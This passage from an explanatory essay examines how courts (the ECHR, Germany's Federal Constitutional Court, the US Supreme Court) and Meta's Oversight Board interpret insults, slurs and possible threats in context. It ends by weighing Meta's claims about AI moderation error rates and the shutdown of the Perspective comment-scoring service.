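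These results don't prove that the people were right and the models wrong. Crowd workers can be too tolerant, and Cercas Curry and colleagues would expect many of them to miss prejudice they have never experienced. A platform can use the measurements to see how its model differs from a particular group of people, but it still has to decide which group to use.

### What the writer meant

Suppose a user posts, "Someone should pay Minister Varo a visit." This could be an invitation or a threat, and each kind of added context helps with a different part of deciding which.

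| What the model receives | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| A rule on veiled threats | A threat need not mention violence |
| The previous message, about a flooded estate her department has ignored | The writer probably wants her to see the damage |
| A local note that a gang uses "a visit" to mean a beating | The phrase may be a threat after all |
| Predicted ratings from women in politics | Many of them would find the post frightening |
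| The writer's earlier posts | Whether this person often jokes, campaigns or threatens |

The model has to combine these clues, and the earlier experiments with threads showed that classifiers given the right message don't always make good use of it. A writer's history can also reveal their religion or sexuality, so a platform might decide that a better guess about one post doesn't justify the intrusion.

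Even with all the information in the table, a model could not determine what the writer intended. Two people could post the same sentence in the same thread, one planning an attack and the other picturing a minister in wellington boots. A human moderator with the same information would also have to guess.

The checklist deals with this through questions that a reader can answer, such as whether the writer appears to endorse a hateful message and whether a reasonable member of the target group would feel attacked. Those may be better questions anyway for deciding whether to leave a post up, since Varo's fear doesn't depend on what the writer intended. Intent matters more if the platform is considering a permanent ban or a call to the police. The platform can then ask the writer to explain, and a person can check whether the story about the flooded estate is true.

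## How do courts and platforms decide cases that turn on context?

Judges had to interpret hostile remarks long before platforms did, and they have more evidence and time. A judge deciding whether "Someone should pay Minister Varo a visit" was a threat could read the whole thread, question the writer and take months to decide, while a moderator may have a few seconds. Judges also publish their reasons, so other people can see which parts of the context changed the result.

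### Facts and value judgements

"Minister Varo took £10,000 from a developer" is a statement of fact, because evidence could prove or disprove it. "Minister Varo is a disgrace" is a value judgement. People can give reasons for it, but nobody can prove it true, so it would be unfair to punish a writer for failing to prove it.

The leading European case is *Lingens v. Austria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1986. The journalist Peter Michael Lingens had criticised Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, for attacking the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal and defending a politician who had served in the SS. An Austrian court held that the expressions "the basest opportunism", "immoral" and "undignified" were defamatory, and fined Lingens 20,000 schillings. It also faulted him for not proving the accusation of opportunism. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that these were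 value judgements and found that Austria had violated his freedom of expression. It also held that politicians must accept more criticism than private individuals, because they knowingly expose themselves to it. Later judgments added that even an opinion needs some basis in fact.

It can be hard to tell whether a post states a fact or expresses an opinion. One German post claimed, with nine exclamation marks, that the country had paid the Taliban 370 million euros in development aid over two years. A Berlin court banned it as a false statement of fact. In 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the Berlin judges had misunderstood the post, which was meant to express an opinion. A fact-checking program that examined only the sentence about the payment could easily have made the same mistake.

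Insults are harder still, because calling someone an "idiot" is also a kind of opinion. An Austrian journalist used the word for the far-right politician Jörg Haider after Haider gave a speech about soldiers of the Second World War. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights found the journalist's conviction disproportionate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. Matscher (1997) dissented in *Case of Oberschlick v. Austria (No. 2)*, arguing that the majority had ignored the fundamental difference between a value judgement and an insult. The DoDo researchers' guidelines for labelling tweets include both views, since they forbid insulting language in legitimate criticism but accept "idiot leader".

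### How German courts weigh an insult

Insult is a crime in Germany, so judges there often have to decide how rude an opinion can legally be. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Clarification of constitutional standards applying to criminal convictions for derogatory statements* (2020) explains four decisions from May 2020, each involving someone who had been convicted of insulting officials or a politician.

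| Writer | Target | Some of the words | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father denied contact with his daughter, on his blog | Judges in his case | "antisocial judicial criminals" | Upheld |
| A library user, in a court application | Head of the city's legal department | "mental anomalies" | Upheld |
| A lawyer, in a formal complaint | Head of a veterinary agency's department | "malicious", "antisocial" | Found to violate free expression |
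| A taxpayer, in a letter to the tax office | A state finance minister | "left-wing failure" | Found to violate free expression |

"Antisocial" appears in both the father's blog and the lawyer's complaint, so the word alone can't explain the different results. The father had attacked the judges repeatedly on a public website, with their names and photographs, until the abuse largely overshadowed his grievance. The lawyer was complaining to the authorities about delays and unpaid expenses. The criminal court had considered the lawyer's words only in the abstract. The constitutional judges required that court to consider the circumstances before punishing him, though they did not declare his complaint lawful.

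German judges have to weigh the harm to a person's honour against the harm to free expression. A remark gets more protection if it contributes to public debate, criticises how somebody uses power, or slips out in a heated argument. It gets less if the speaker planned it, if it mainly stirs up feeling against a person, or if it reaches a large audience.

They can skip this weighing only in three narrow situations:

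- Calumny: the remark has no discernible connection to a factual dispute and serves only to denigrate someone.
- Formal invective: the speaker deliberately uses an extreme, socially taboo term of abuse.
- An attack on human dignity: the remark denies a particular person the core of their humanity.

A word list could help only with formal invective, and even then judges have to ask whether the speaker chose the word deliberately or blurted it out.

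A court can also go wrong by excusing too much. Renate Künast, a Green member of parliament and former minister, wanted Facebook to identify who had written 22 abusive comments about her. The comments responded to a post about a remark she had made in a 1986 debate on paedophilia. A Frankfurt court later ruled that the post misquoted her. According to DW's *Politician told to put up with derogatory comments* (2019), a Berlin court considered even "piece of shit" and "old, filthy Green pig" allowable in certain contexts. Berlin's courts eventually accepted that 12 of the comments might be criminal, as DW's *Facebook abuse* (2022) reports.

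The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) overturned the ruling on the other ten and sent the case back to Berlin. The appeal judges there had treated calumny, one of the exceptions, as the only test for a criminal insult, so they never weighed Künast's interests against the commenters'. The constitutional judges added that the public has an interest in protecting politicians, since people will avoid public life if they aren't protected. They said that courts may consider how many people made a statement.

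The court ruled on the subject again in December 2025, in a decision published by the law journal HRRS as *BVerfG 1 BvR 986/25* (2026). A retired police officer had objected to COVID-19 rules at his son's school. In emails to the school he condemned "fascistoid" orders and hoped that somebody would one day cleanse public offices of fascists. Lower courts fined him 5,600 euros for insulting the headteacher.

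The constitutional judges overturned the ruling. They found that "fascistoid" plainly described the rules, which the headteacher had not made. The remark about cleansing public offices did concern him, but it was connected to the dispute, so the lower court should have weighed it. Statement's *Two rulings in favour of free speech* reports that, in a companion case, the judges criticised a court for looking up the words in "psychiatric mob" but ignoring the context, which was the writer's complaint about staff who had restrained him in hospital.

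The December decision also explains how to interpret a post without knowing what its writer intended. Judges must ask what an unbiased average reader would understand from the words and the visible circumstances. If a remark is ambiguous, they can't convict on the harmful meaning until they have given good reasons for rejecting any plausible harmless one. Before convicting anyone over the post about paying Varo a visit, a judge would have to rule out that it was an invitation to see the flooded estate.

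### Exaggeration in American law

The United States has no general law against insults. A politician who sues over a remark normally has to show that it was a false statement of fact, and that the writer knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. "Piece of shit" isn't a statement of fact, so Künast would almost certainly have lost in a US court.

American judges also tolerate threats that aren't meant seriously. At a protest in 1966, a young man named Robert Watts said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969, calling the remark "political hyperbole". The judges relied on the political setting, the audience's laughter, and the "if", which is the only one of these clues that a transcript of the sentence alone would have preserved.

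The American Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. An American platform can therefore ban insults that an American court would protect, and most large platforms do.

### One word in a quarrel

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review disputed decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its wider recommendations.

The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* concerns an argument on Facebook in January 2021. One user said that people protesting in Moscow for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny were schoolchildren, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used". The user also called Navalny a "pocket clown" and people who took their grandparents to the protests "morons". An elderly protester replied that many kinds of people had taken part, and ended by calling the critic a "cowardly bot".

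The critic reported the reply, and Facebook removed it. Its rules prohibited negative claims about a private person's character if that person complained, and "cowardly" was such a claim, though "bot" was not. The protester appealed, and a reviewer reached the same conclusion within four minutes.

The Board agreed that the reply broke the rule but ordered Facebook to restore it, because the rule took no account of the conversation. The critic had joined a public argument and used language at least as harsh as the protester's. Pro-government commenters had also tried to drown out the opposition online, so the protester had some reason to suspect a "bot", though the Board had no evidence that this critic worked for the government.

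Facebook argued that personal attacks drive people out of discussions, and that it had already balanced free expression against safety when it wrote the rule. The rule sensibly let the target of an insult decide whether it mattered, but it also let someone insult a crowd of protesters and then have a protester's reply removed.

The Board recommended telling users when a single word had caused a removal, so they could repost the rest. Meta later began warning some users that a post might break its rules and giving them a chance to delete it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users who received these warnings deleted their posts more than 20% of the time.

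### Slurs in a protest and in a lesson

The Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* case concerned a 22-second video, shared by a regional news outlet, of demonstrators chanting at President Iván Duque. They criticised his tax reform, called him a "son of a bitch" and told him to stop being a "marica" on television. Facebook removed the video because "marica" was on its list of slurs against gay men. Colombians also use the word to mean "dude" or "idiot", but the Board agreed with Facebook that casual use could still harm gay people and that none of the exceptions for slurs applied.

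The Board nevertheless ordered Facebook to restore the video as newsworthy. The slur occurred once, in a chant about the president during protests of national importance, in a country whose media could have been more diverse. Facebook had argued that the public interest did not outweigh the harm. All Board members accepted restoring the video, and a minority added that removing it had also violated the right to peaceful assembly. The decision is best read as a judgement about the video as a record of events, so it would give less protection to someone who typed the same insult under a photograph of the president.

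A slur can also be the subject of a post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer Arab culture that posted pictures of words used against effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the writer did not condone the words and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post:

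1. The first left it up.
2. The second removed it as hate speech.
3. The third restored it after an appeal.
4. The fourth removed it again.
5. The fifth rejected another appeal.

Meta restored the post only after an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it. The Board called the removal a clear error, and Meta agreed. Nobody could explain why the post was removed, because moderators did not record their reasons. The moderators' Arabic was not the cause, but their guidance was in English, and the Board recommended translating it into their dialects.

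Sometimes a moderator never receives the relevant context. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, the post used anti-LGBTQ language to condemn the government of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. The moderator who removed one of its images could not see the other seven. More training would not have helped much, and neither would a better model that received the same single image.

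### The Rabat factors and a campaign meme

The Board's 2025 decision on immigration divided its members more deeply. The majority relied on the Rabat Plan of Action to judge the danger of a post. UN experts agreed on the plan in 2012, and it lists six factors for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime.

In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), the Oversight Board considered a meme that Poland's far-right Confederation alliance posted before the 2024 European elections. It showed a Black man behind Prime Minister Donald Tusk, with a joke that Tusk was bringing voters a "murzyn" from the EU's migration pact. Many Poles consider this word for a Black person derogatory. The table applies the six factors to the meme, using the facts in the decision.

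| Rabat factor | The Polish meme |
|---|---|
| Social and political context | Immigration was a major election issue, and vigilante "civic patrols" had targeted foreigners |
| Speaker's position | A political party with a sizeable following |
| Intent | To win votes and, in the majority's view, to exploit racist feeling |
| Content and form | A joke with a disputed slur, and a caption criticising the migration pact |
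| Reach | About 170,000 views |
| Likelihood and closeness of harm | No call for violence, but many similar posts could encourage it |

Meta had left the meme up. It considered the word historically neutral and worried that banning it would cause wrongful removals because the word resembled others. The majority ordered Meta to remove the post and recommended adding the word to its list of Polish slurs. The majority pointed out that Poland's language council had advised against the word in 2020 and that Black people in Poland had campaigned against it.

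A minority thought the word was offensive but not clearly a slur under Meta's definition. They also objected that the post called only for voting, and that almost any post could contribute to some "cumulative" harm. The majority replied that a platform can't wait for violence to become imminent, and that removing a post is much less serious than punishing its author.

The minority's worry about cumulative harm is reasonable, because a platform could use the idea to justify removing almost any hostile opinion about immigration. The idea is less troubling here because the majority said the same meme would have been acceptable without the slur. Confederation could have made its whole argument against the migration pact in other words.

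The second post the Board considered was from a German page and said that the country needed no more immigrant "gang rape specialists". Meta prohibited calling immigrants sexual predators, but only if a post referred to more than half of them. Meta found it unclear whether this post did, and left it up. A majority of the Board read the post as an attack on immigrants in general and ordered its removal. They recommended that Meta presume such statements refer to a whole group unless the writer adds a word like "some". The minority denied that the post referred to most immigrants, and thought the presumption would burden people discussing a legitimate subject.

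A 50% threshold is a strange way to interpret an insult, because people who call immigrants rapists rarely have a percentage in mind. Similarly, people who say "mosquitoes carry malaria" don't mean that most mosquitoes do. The majority's solution would catch more abuse, but a hostile writer could evade it by adding "some".

Meta also treated unclear posts inconsistently. In 2022 its policy said that it might remove a quoted or reclaimed slur if the writer's intention was unclear. In the German case, however, it left up a post calling immigrants rapists because it was unclear how many immigrants the writer meant.

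### Meta's looser rules

In January 2025, six months after tightening its rule on "Zionist", Meta relaxed several other rules. As the Oversight Board explains, the company added that its policies should allow insulting language and calls for exclusion in discussions of politics or religion, including immigration. It continued to ban claims that most migrants are violent criminals or sexual predators, but began to allow claims that most of them are thieves. It also planned to focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations and to rely more on users' reports for the rest.

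Meta argued that its rules had become too restrictive on subjects that people discuss openly in parliament and on television. The argument has some merit, because classifiers do confuse opinions about border policy with hostility to immigrants, so a platform that uses them less will wrongly remove fewer opinions. A minority of the Board also worried that people would lose trust in a platform if they thought its moderation of political views was biased.

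"Most migrants are thieves" demeans people for being migrants rather than expressing a view about policy, and a person can argue for closed borders without saying it. The Board also criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights.

Relying on users' reports is also a problem because the people who see a post may all agree with it. Only one user reported the German post, which had about 9,000 views. Meta also did not tell the people who reported the two immigration posts that it had not prioritised their reports for review.

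### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use newer AI systems for more of its moderation. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, employees were telling the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". They said the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had only half their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

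Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating posts and found 10% more real violations. If both figures are right, the systems are not making fewer mistakes simply by removing fewer posts.

Still, an average can hide the very problem that the employees described. Suppose that a test produced these numbers of mistakes, which are invented:

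| Language of the posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 76 |
| Arabic | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 96 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in Arabic. It could also make more mistakes on jokes, quotations or reclaimed slurs despite making fewer overall, since most violating posts are probably easier to judge than these.

The 13% is also a comparison, not an error rate. It would be the same if mistakes fell from 100 to 87 per 1,000 decisions or from 10 to 8.7. If the AI made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, it would make 74% more mistakes in total.

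What Meta counted as a mistake also matters. If it checked decisions against its written policy, a system that removed "cowardly bot" under the old rule would have counted as correct, even though the Board found the rule too strict. The employees' accounts also have limits, because they were defending colleagues' jobs and perhaps their own, and they are more likely to hear about decisions that went wrong than about the many that nobody disputed.

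A review published in 2022 gives an earlier reason to ask for separate figures by language. Meta had commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and had missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may also have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. BSR found no intentional bias, but Meta still removed posts by Palestinians that followed the rules.

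The Oversight Board took up the use of LLMs in moderation in 2026 and invited public comments. CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* in October. It accepts that LLMs could review more posts and give users better explanations, but warns that they may miss coded hate, such as the juice box emoji, which some people use for Jews because "juice" sounds similar.

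Smaller sites that use Perspective to score comments will soon need a replacement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stop working after December 31, 2026. It stopped taking requests from new users in February, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a separate scoring service has fallen. A newspaper that hides comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective can't assume the same threshold will work elsewhere, because another program's 0.8 may mean something different. Its editors will have to test the replacement on their own readers' comments, including the angry ones they want to keep.
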